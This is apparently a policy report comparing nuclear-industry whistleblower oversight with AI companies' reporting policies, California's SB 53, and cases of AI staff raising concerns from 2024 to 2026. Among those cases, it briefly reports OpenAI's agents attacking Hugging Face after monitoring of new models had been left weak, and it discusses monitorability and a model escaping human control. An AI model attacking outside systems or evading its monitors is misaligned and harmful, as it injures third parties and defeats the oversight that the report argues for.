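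The threat may have failed because Northeast had little reason to fear the regulator. According to TIME, the NRC had known about the full fuel transfers since at least 1987 and done nothing. When an NRC official visited in June 1995 to discuss Galatis's concerns, he met the company's licensing staff but would not meet Galatis. A draft NRC inspection report about the pool turned up in Northeast's files. The company had a lot to lose if the NRC acted (L in the model), but it could reasonably think a whistleblower's report was unlikely to make the NRC act (p).

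In August 1995 Galatis petitioned the NRC to suspend Unit 1's licence, punish Northeast for false statements and refuse the licence amendment it wanted. In October, an NRC official replied that the petition was outside the scope of the relevant rules. Two weeks later the NRC granted the amendment, and Northeast began moving fuel the next morning.

Although Galatis had formally lost, Unit 1 was still shut when TIME published its article, which credited him with the shutdown. The NRC then used its powers much more forcefully. In August 1996 the NRC (1996) ordered an independent assessment of Northeast's efforts to fix design and management problems at all three Millstone reactors. In October, an independent review for the NRC (1996) attributed the plant's continuing trouble with employees' concerns to its work environment and management failures. Two dozen Millstone employees had said in recent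 years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety issues, according to TIME, and the NRC had fined Northeast in two of those cases.

A second order, the NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996), dealt directly with the treatment of employees. Before restarting any reactor, Northeast had to produce a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and ensuring that people could raise them without fear (NRC, 1998). The company also had to hire an independent organisation, with no previous direct involvement with Millstone, to oversee the plan. This organisation reported its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften them first.

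Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved them. From May 1997, the consultants, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant on how Northeast was treating its employees, according to an NRC briefing. In May 1998, almost 19 months after the order, the Commission agreed that the company had improved enough to support the restart of Unit 3. The NRC (1999) recorded that the consultants' oversight was to continue. Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, agreed that the company had since maintained a healthy environment for seven months with little help from the consultants.

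The October order probably gave Millstone's staff more leverage than any retaliation award could have. A closed reactor earns nothing but still costs a lot to maintain, and Northeast could not reopen one until outsiders were satisfied that its employees felt able to speak up. So a manager who punished an engineer in 1997 was putting the restart at risk.

It is less clear that the law was responsible. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in The Day, a local newspaper whose reporters investigated the plant in the 1990s, says that the NRC "cracked down hard only after media and political pressure grew". The NRC had the same legal powers in 1996 as in 1993, when Galatis was asking for a consultant. A council set up by the State of Connecticut also complained that confusion over which agency should respond to whistleblowers delayed the process. Galatis could petition the NRC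 openly, and newspapers reported it. SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or within the company, so if the state ignores an AI employee's report, the employee has no protected way to create the same pressure.

### Chilled workplaces at Watts Bar and St. Lucie

After Millstone, the NRC paid more attention to whether employees were willing to speak up. In a 1996 policy statement, it said it expected companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. If this fear affects a whole group of workers, the NRC calls the workplace "chilled" and may send the company a public letter demanding improvements. It sent one in 2016 to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, about its Watts Bar plant. Workers there still made 11 allegations to the NRC in 2023, but only three in 2025 (NRC, 2026).

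More recently, allegations from people at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment. Most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers.

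Inspectors also interviewed 12 people in other departments, who felt free to raise concerns. But most of them were reluctant to use the plant's employee concerns programme, which serves much the same purpose as SB 53's anonymous channel. Safety staff at an AI company could likewise avoid a channel that satisfies the law.

The NRC kept returning to St. Lucie. In March 2025, its inspectors interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems. Outside allegations about the plant fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026). Operators may have started trusting their managers again, or they may have given up on the NRC, but the interviews make the first explanation more likely. The NRC achieved this without a formal letter or a shutdown, though it needed inspectors who could enter the plant and question the staff,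 which no state official can routinely do at an AI company.

The plant had a previous retaliation case. According to Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a vice president cancelled a contract worker's assignment partly because the worker had entered a concern in St. Lucie's system for reporting problems. The worker was employed by another company, Framatome, but the NRC fined the plant's owner as the source of the retaliation and cited the vice president personally. SB 53 would not protect a contractor who lost an assignment at an AI company in this way.

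### What the NRC's figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and their suppliers in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. Each allegation can contain several concerns. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about materials, but in 2024 the rates were 18% and 39%. An unsubstantiated concern may still have been reasonable. However, the NRC has hundreds of technical rules to apply and still confirms only about one in five reactor concerns. Officials assessing reports about AI models would have far less to check them against.

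Retaliation was the largest category of concern in 2024, although wilful or careless rule-breaking was more common if one includes falsified records and counterfeit parts. Only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors included enough facts to suggest that an employer had punished someone for speaking up. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the retaliation concerns from 2024, although most of those that merited investigation were still open. It had closed few of the cases with enough facts, and 83% of those closed cases ended because the employee withdrew.

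NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* gives the number of retaliation investigations in each fiscal year, which ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 16 |
| 2022 | 10 | 12 |
| 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| 2024 | 19 | 18 |
| 2025 | 23 | 25 |

*NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents nuclear companies, reports that the 2025 total is still little more than half the average of 40 in the four years before the pandemic. It adds that the NRC no longer publishes how many investigations substantiated wrongdoing, so outsiders cannot tell from the annual report whether complaints now succeed more often.

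The NRC's fines are small. It took 71 serious enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Only 12 included a proposed fine, and none of those was against a reactor operator. The proposed fines totaled $203,400, about a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The 2024 total was $188,000, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. The NRC regards the many violations without fines as a good sign, because it thinks most companies find and correct their own mistakes. It may also be going easy on them. Fear of such small fines can hardly explain why a nuclear company would listen to its inspectors.

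These figures and the earlier history suggest that a strong regulator does not end retaliation. Mackowiak, Atchison and the Millstone employees all worked under NRC oversight, and St. Lucie's operators stopped trusting their managers almost three decades after the Millstone orders. The statistics cannot measure how many others kept quiet, or how often a manager gave way because an inspector could have called the NRC.

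### What an AI law could copy without licences

The licence seems to be the main source of leverage in the nuclear industry. A company may not run a reactor without one, so the NRC can make reopening conditional on almost anything, including how managers treat engineers. Pending bills in Congress that would let officials block dangerous models would give them a weaker version of this power. An AI company could usually keep selling its existing models while it argued about a new one, so a blocked release would often cost it less than a closed reactor costs a utility.

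The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at reactor sites. An employee can show them a bad weld the same day, which makes reporting easier and makes the regulator more likely to understand the problem. A law could place officials inside AI companies without setting up a licensing system. It would have to protect employees who talk to those officials better than Mackowiak was protected, whose name the inspector confirmed to his employer.

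An ordinary statute would be enough to apply other nuclear rules to AI companies, such as the requirement to resolve an inspector's report before work resumes. A law could require an AI company to give its safety staff enough independence to record a serious finding, and to answer each finding in writing before releasing the model. Managers could still overrule the staff, but one of them would have to sign the answer. Skipping this step would break the law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee in California who reported it.

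The NRC's rules also require a licence holder to report information with significant implications for public health and safety within two working days of identifying it. SB 53's incident rules mostly apply only after actual harm. But the nuclear duty applies only once the company itself has identified the information as significant, so a company can avoid reporting by never making that judgment. A version for AI would work better if a written warning from a safety team member were enough to start the two-day period.

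A state or federal agency could also punish retaliation without waiting for the employee to sue. The NRC says in *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* that it acts against companies, and sometimes the individuals responsible, so that retaliation does not frighten other employees into silence. This power would be useful at AI companies, where staff may prefer a private settlement to years in court. After a settlement, nobody else has a claim to bring, and colleagues learn only that the person who objected has left.

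Independent oversight like Little Harbor's would be harder to impose on an AI company. California's Attorney General could ask for a similar monitor when settling a lawsuit against one, and a judge could enforce the agreement. But at Millstone, Northeast lost revenue every day until the consultants were satisfied. An AI company would keep selling its models while under a monitor, so it would be under much less pressure to satisfy the monitor quickly.

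## What company policies and surveys reveal

No inspectors routinely question staff at AI companies the way NRC inspectors did at St. Lucie, so outsiders have to judge a company's reporting channels mainly from its published policies and its answers to questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found that only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026.

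### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company raise any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Good faith here means a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. The policy's scope is much broader than that of SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause. A contractor who thinks a model gives dangerous medical advice could use OpenAI's channel, but SB 53 would not protect them.

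OpenAI treats reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigates credible allegations, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

A safety concern, such as a weak safeguard or a gap in testing, gets a review instead of a formal investigation. The Compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. It can also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already involves the appropriate people.

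In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this procedure helps a researcher whose boss is uninformed but does little for one whose boss has read the test results and disagrees. OpenAI warns staff that "not every concern may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction". The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

How an employee describes a problem could therefore affect how the company handles it. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, as an example of a safety concern. But it classes violations of law as misconduct, and a large developer breaks SB 53 if it skips a test promised in its frontier AI framework. An engineer who reports the skipped test as a violation of law has a better claim to an investigation and an update within 30 days than one who reports it as a safety concern.

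OpenAI's policy bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Under the policy, OpenAI decides whether a punishment was really performance management, whereas a court would decide that in a lawsuit under California law.

OpenAI's policy also allows staff to go to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. It directs them to the California Attorney General's hotline to report breaches of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues.

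### What changed after SB 53 took effect

OpenAI issued its revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, 11 days after SB 53 took effect. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the policy grew from 3 pages to 13 and gained a separate category for AI safety. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old version, but the company replied that it was already revising it. The timing and the policy's references to SB 53 suggest that the law influenced at least part of the revision.

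OpenAI (2026) says it introduced its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports, in April 2024, so SB 53 did not prompt the company to create it.

AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy does not mention SB 53's monthly updates for people who make reports, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice to staff. The gap on monthly updates is wider than AIWI suggests, because the 30-day update appears only in the procedure for misconduct. Someone who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would go through the safety review, for which OpenAI gives no timetable.

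OpenAI may do all of these things even though its policy doesn't describe them. But an employee who relies on the policy would not learn that directors should hear about a report within a few months, and that might be the best reason to report. AIWI also warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, because American employment contracts tend to preserve management's discretion. The contractor worried about medical advice would therefore have to trust OpenAI to follow its policy.

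In December 2025, Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own rules on catastrophic risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first frontier company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This seems generous, since SB 53 was about to take effect. Under the December version, staff could report anonymously through an outside provider's system. Reports went to the executive responsible for the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that executive.

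Anthropic posted a revised version on 24 March 2026. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. An engineer who is unsure whether a shortcut breaks the rules can now ask without accusing anyone. Anthropic has not published its broader whistleblowing policy, which covers violations of law.

A channel for reporting breaches of company commitments is less useful when those commitments are weak. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development in the third version of the RSP, so that a pause now depends partly on what competitors do. If a researcher asks the company to stop training a model and it refuses, the researcher may no longer be able to report the refusal as a breach. Anthropic says staff may also report credible safety concerns that don't involve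 a breach of a specific policy, so the researcher could still use the channel but would have a weaker argument.

The other American companies disclose less, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta lets only its staff read its full whistleblowing policy. In spring 2026 it said it was still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and dangers from catastrophic risk. Its wording was close to that of SB 53, which had for months required large frontier developers to have such a process. Meta said it plans to send the reports to its chief AI officer, its director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance function, but did not mention its board.

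Google describes its reporting channels and bans retaliation in its code of conduct, which also applies to Google DeepMind. It told the institute that its whistleblowing policy had not changed since the previous year, though it may have added the notices and directors' reports without counting them as a change. xAI has published no policy. It has stated that employees may tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", but SB 53 does not require a danger to be imminent. The institute does not grade Microsoft but names it as a company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics.

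### How outsiders rate the policies

The institute rated the quality of whistleblowing policies by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10. It took most of the features from international standards, including the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and added some specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and gave a feature zero if it found no information about it.

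| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the reporting system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, so its scores are based on an earlier one.

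The gaps between the top three companies are too small to mean much. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way communication, although according to its policy, the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. Full marks for that feature would raise its average to about 5.6.

Google had not published a policy but scored higher than OpenAI because the institute gave credit for questionnaire answers it could not verify. For example, Google received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, while OpenAI received half marks and Anthropic none. Without a published promise to point to, a Google researcher would be unwise to rely on that score when deciding whether to call a reporter.

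Google and Anthropic also received full marks for protecting reports to external AI safety bodies. If those bodies include private evaluators, the two companies protect reports that California law does not. The researcher who sent alarming results to a friend at an outside evaluator might then have a defence under company policy, though a court probably wouldn't enforce it.

The row on oversight matters most for judging whether the channels work. None of the nine companies scored above zero for measuring outcomes, such as retaliation and the satisfaction of people who report concerns, or for having an outsider certify the system. Meta's score of 2 came entirely from its staff training.

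A panel of experts also graded each company's governance, considering its legal structure, treatment of dissent and written policy. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their whistleblowing policies. The clearest case was Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

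*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises that staff might accuse a company of breaking. It scores 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture, audits and board oversight, was 20%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. A company that matched the highest score on every governance criterion would get 75%, so most companies could improve considerably by copying what others already promise.

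Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, which also makes a breach harder to report under section 1102.5. Some companies have revised their frameworks since the study, so individual scores may be out of date.

### What experts and staff think

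Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce AI risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to discrimination. Between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective, depending on the type of risk. Support was somewhat higher for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91%.

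The experts' support provides little evidence about protection under weak regulation because, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, the survey assumed each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. The survey also provides little evidence of what AI company staff think, since only about six of the experts worked in industry.

AIWI says many employees do not know their company's reporting system exists until it is too late, but gives no figure for AI companies. It also cites evidence from finance that reporting concerns internally can be risky. About 75% of successful whistleblowers who went to the Securities and Exchange Commission had first raised their concern inside their company, as had 95% of whistleblowers in the documented retaliation cases.

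The second figure is partly unsurprising, since an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But safety staff who want to change a release can rarely avoid the risk of punishment by reporting only to the state.

A survey could show whether staff know about their company's reporting channels and trust them, but the result would depend heavily on who answered. AIWI supports insiders who want to raise concerns, so people who volunteered to answer its survey would probably be more worried than their colleagues. If the company ran the survey, frightened employees might not believe their answers were anonymous. An outside body could avoid both problems by drawing a random sample from the full staff list and keeping individual answers from the company.

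The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could meet that target even if everyone on its safety team was afraid, because the team is usually a small part of the workforce. At St. Lucie, the fear was concentrated in one department. An AI company would need to report results for safety staff separately, in groups large enough that managers couldn't identify individuals.

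### Measuring influence over decisions

AIWI wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and how satisfied the reporters are. It notes that Anthropic has already informally shared some information about the use of its reporting channel in a review with the evaluator METR. These figures would help show whether staff trust the system, but not whether they have influence over decisions, since a researcher could receive prompt replies, suffer no retaliation and still lose every argument about a release.

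A company could measure influence more directly by recording each specific request from safety staff, such as a request for another week of testing or a stricter filter. The record would include the evidence staff offered, who decided, and whether that person granted all, part or none of the request. It should also include requests that staff withdrew.

The percentage of requests granted would be misleading by itself. Staff who expect to lose may ask only for small changes, so the percentage could rise as their influence fell. Someone who did not know whether managers had granted each request could rate how serious the danger was and how much the request would cost the company. If managers granted only the cheap requests, staff would have little leverage even though they could raise concerns.

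Researchers could use such records to study the effect of SB 53, which protects employees but not contractors, by comparing similar requests from both groups before and after the law took effect in January 2026. If employees' requests began to succeed more often while contractors' did not, the law would be a plausible reason. The comparison would work best for people who ran similar tests on the same models, since companies may give contractors less important work. Still, a single company might have too few serious disputes for a reliable answer.

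Lawyers would probably object to these records, because people injured in an accident could demand them in court. But SB 53 already requires large developers to prepare part of the material for quarterly reports to directors, and they could publish those reports with names and sensitive technical details removed. The reports would still omit disputes that staff settled in an ordinary meeting without using the anonymous channel, and a right to report may have its greatest effect on those disputes.

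## What happened when AI company staff raised concerns, 2024 to 2026

The public record consists mostly of disputes that went badly, in which somebody lost a job, resigned in protest or talked to a reporter. Disputes that staff settle in an ordinary meeting leave little for outsiders to study. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI.

| Case | Who heard the concern | Did a statute protect it? | What happened to the employee | Did the company change course? |
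|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher refuses OpenAI's exit agreement, 2024 | The press | No | Had already decided to leave | Yes, after press coverage |
| Whistleblowers challenge OpenAI's secrecy terms, 2024 | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Not publicly known | Unclear |
| A researcher criticises OpenAI's security, 2023–24 | Executives and directors | Probably not | Dismissed, for a disputed reason | Unclear |
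| An executive opposes an OpenAI product, January 2026 | People inside the company | Only if she suspected a violation of law | Dismissed, for a disputed reason | Unclear |
| Two employees warn OpenAI about weak monitoring, before July 2026 | Executives | Possibly | Not publicly known | Only after an attack |
| OpenAI accuses three researchers of mishandling information, autumn 2026 | Allegedly, a private safety group | Probably not | Dismissed, for a disputed reason | No sign of it |
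| A researcher resigns from Anthropic, September 2026 | The public | No | Left voluntarily | Unclear |

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Whistleblower law offered him little help, because he wanted to warn the public about dangers that were not illegal. OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the agreements.

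OpenAI had a practical reason to back down, since few researchers would want to join a company that might take back pay they had already earned. SB 53 might have helped Kokotajlo less than the publicity did, because its ban on gag clauses covers only protected reports, so a company could still forbid public criticism.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risk. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

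OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both existed before the letter, so they were not concessions to its signatories. They also gave staff no way to consult an independent organisation, which became a serious problem two years later.

The insiders seem to have had more effect on politicians. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited press coverage of the insiders' warnings in a 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Trahan has since helped draft several federal bills on frontier AI. California's SB 53 includes some of what the letter asked for, though not the right to go public.

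In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. They had a firmer legal basis than they would have had for a complaint about a dangerous model, because the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids such agreements and no comparable federal rule covered dangerous models.

The complaint did lead to questions about safety. On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). The letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked who received reports from OpenAI's whistleblowing channels. It also asked whether independent experts could test the company's systems before release, and whether government agencies could test its next model. In August another senator, Chuck Grassley, asked about the nondisclosure agreements and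 cited the SEC complaint, according to Longterm Wiki. Nine months later he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA). It is unclear whether the SEC acted against OpenAI.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. In a podcast interview, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident he gave the memo to board members, and the company reprimanded him. He had also refused to sign the letter in which most of OpenAI's staff demanded that the board resign during the 2023 fight over Altman's job.

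OpenAI said it fired him over a leak. He said he had shown a safety planning document to three outside researchers to get their comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later.

Weak security is not necessarily illegal, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably not have covered the memo. SB 53 would protect a covered employee who sent the same warning to a superior and had good grounds to think that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe. The AWPA would make this simpler by protecting reports of security lapses directly. Neither law would protect sharing the planning document with the outside researchers, because they were not officials or colleagues.

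### An executive's objection to a product

In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had objected weeks earlier to the risky launch of a planned "adult mode" and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

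SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause would almost certainly not have covered her objections, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident of a kind the law lists. Explicit material might harm many children, but across separate conversations. Section 1102.5 would have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one that protects minors.

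Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no employee can prove that her dismissal was retaliation. This is somewhat too pessimistic for California, where SB 497's 90-day presumption of retaliation would help an employee if section 1102.5 protected her objections. Her main difficulty would be showing that she had reported suspected lawbreaking rather than just told the company that the product was a bad idea. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, similarly has to connect safety to illegality.

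### A warning about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cited *The New York Times*.

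SB 53 had probably taken effect by then. It would have protected the two for giving the warning if they were covered employees with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. If OpenAI had publicly promised the monitoring that was missing, section 1102.5 could also have protected them. It is not publicly known whether either employee suffered for speaking up, or whether they considered going to the state.

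The executives' answer fits the bargaining model well. A delay would certainly have done the company some harm, while the danger was uncertain and the state had no power to require better monitoring. If the executives considered a possible report to the Attorney General, it did not change their decision.

The attack then made weak monitoring a serious problem. In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face breach and its new monitors had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers already knew about the attack when they built the system, so the replay is not a fair test of what monitoring would have achieved in July. But it suggests that the two employees had identified a fault the company could have done something about.

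### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

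Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that the company brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". Two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies made four commitments, including to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", is not legally enforceable.

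*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), says that OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after Brockman signed. It argues that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch works on behalf of AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral. The company's actions are also less contradictory than the commentary suggests, since a company can give evaluators access and still want to control which employees talk to them and what they share.

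OpenAI first said that it had fired the researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". On 9 October it defended the decision on X, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled.

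According to press reports, some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Disappearing messages look suspicious to an employer, and they also prevent employees from proving that they shared nothing confidential.

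The researchers say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They told their story in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It describes three rather different situations:

- Korbak was working on an investigation without precedent, while OpenAI was still writing its rules for it. He tried to follow the policies as they then stood. He later wrote that the company had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
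- Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He worked with directors and top executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

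If these accounts are accurate, Wang's case does not look like whistleblowing, because she describes an accident and Korbak and Balesni describe routine collaboration. Balesni, however, wrote that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them, and deny leaking a story about less monitorable model designs to *The Information*, a technology publication.

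### Whether the law protected the three

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

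Bullock is right about which recipients California's statutes list. Extending the law to give staff a general right to share secrets with any private safety group would be hard to defend, since the group might publish them or pass them to a competitor. The case for protecting disclosures to METR is stronger because OpenAI had invited METR in and assigned Korbak to talk to it. Redwood Research had also taken part in the investigation, and Nolan reports that the two groups had six days of access. A law could protect good-faith communication with an evaluator about the matter the company asked it to examine, without covering private conversations about anything else.

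The three might still have a claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. If, for example, Balesni had warned a superior that an unmonitorable model could escape human control and kill many people, SB 53 might protect that warning, even though it would not protect a later message to Greenblatt. If the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information.

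Much would depend on how clear OpenAI's rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says that the company was developing them "in real time" and that staff no longer know where the line is. If Korbak had plainly broken a written rule, OpenAI would have a strong defence, but the rule would look more like an excuse if managers had tolerated the same conduct from other employees. It is unclear whether any of the three has sued.

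The dismissals may affect people who would never contact an outsider. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. The three had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because safety staff who saw the company dismiss METR's contact would naturally become more cautious with evaluators. In the bargaining model, this raises c, what an employee stands to lose by speaking, even for reports that the law protects, since few employees know exactly which ones it covers.

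The researchers urged OpenAI to place outside safety auditors inside the company as promised, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external organisations. The last request would take very little effort, and clear rules would also let OpenAI discipline a real leaker without frightening everyone else. OpenAI defended the dismissals in its public reply.

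### Why some staff resigned in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI, and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

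SB 53 would not have helped Coxon much. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a company builds a model's general abilities from huge amounts of data, so he was probably not a covered employee. His warning was also about the direction of the whole industry. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he compared AI development to science fiction films such as *Terminator*. The Attorney General could not have opened an investigation based on such a warning, and a confidential report would have given the state no information that Hubinger was unwilling to share in public.

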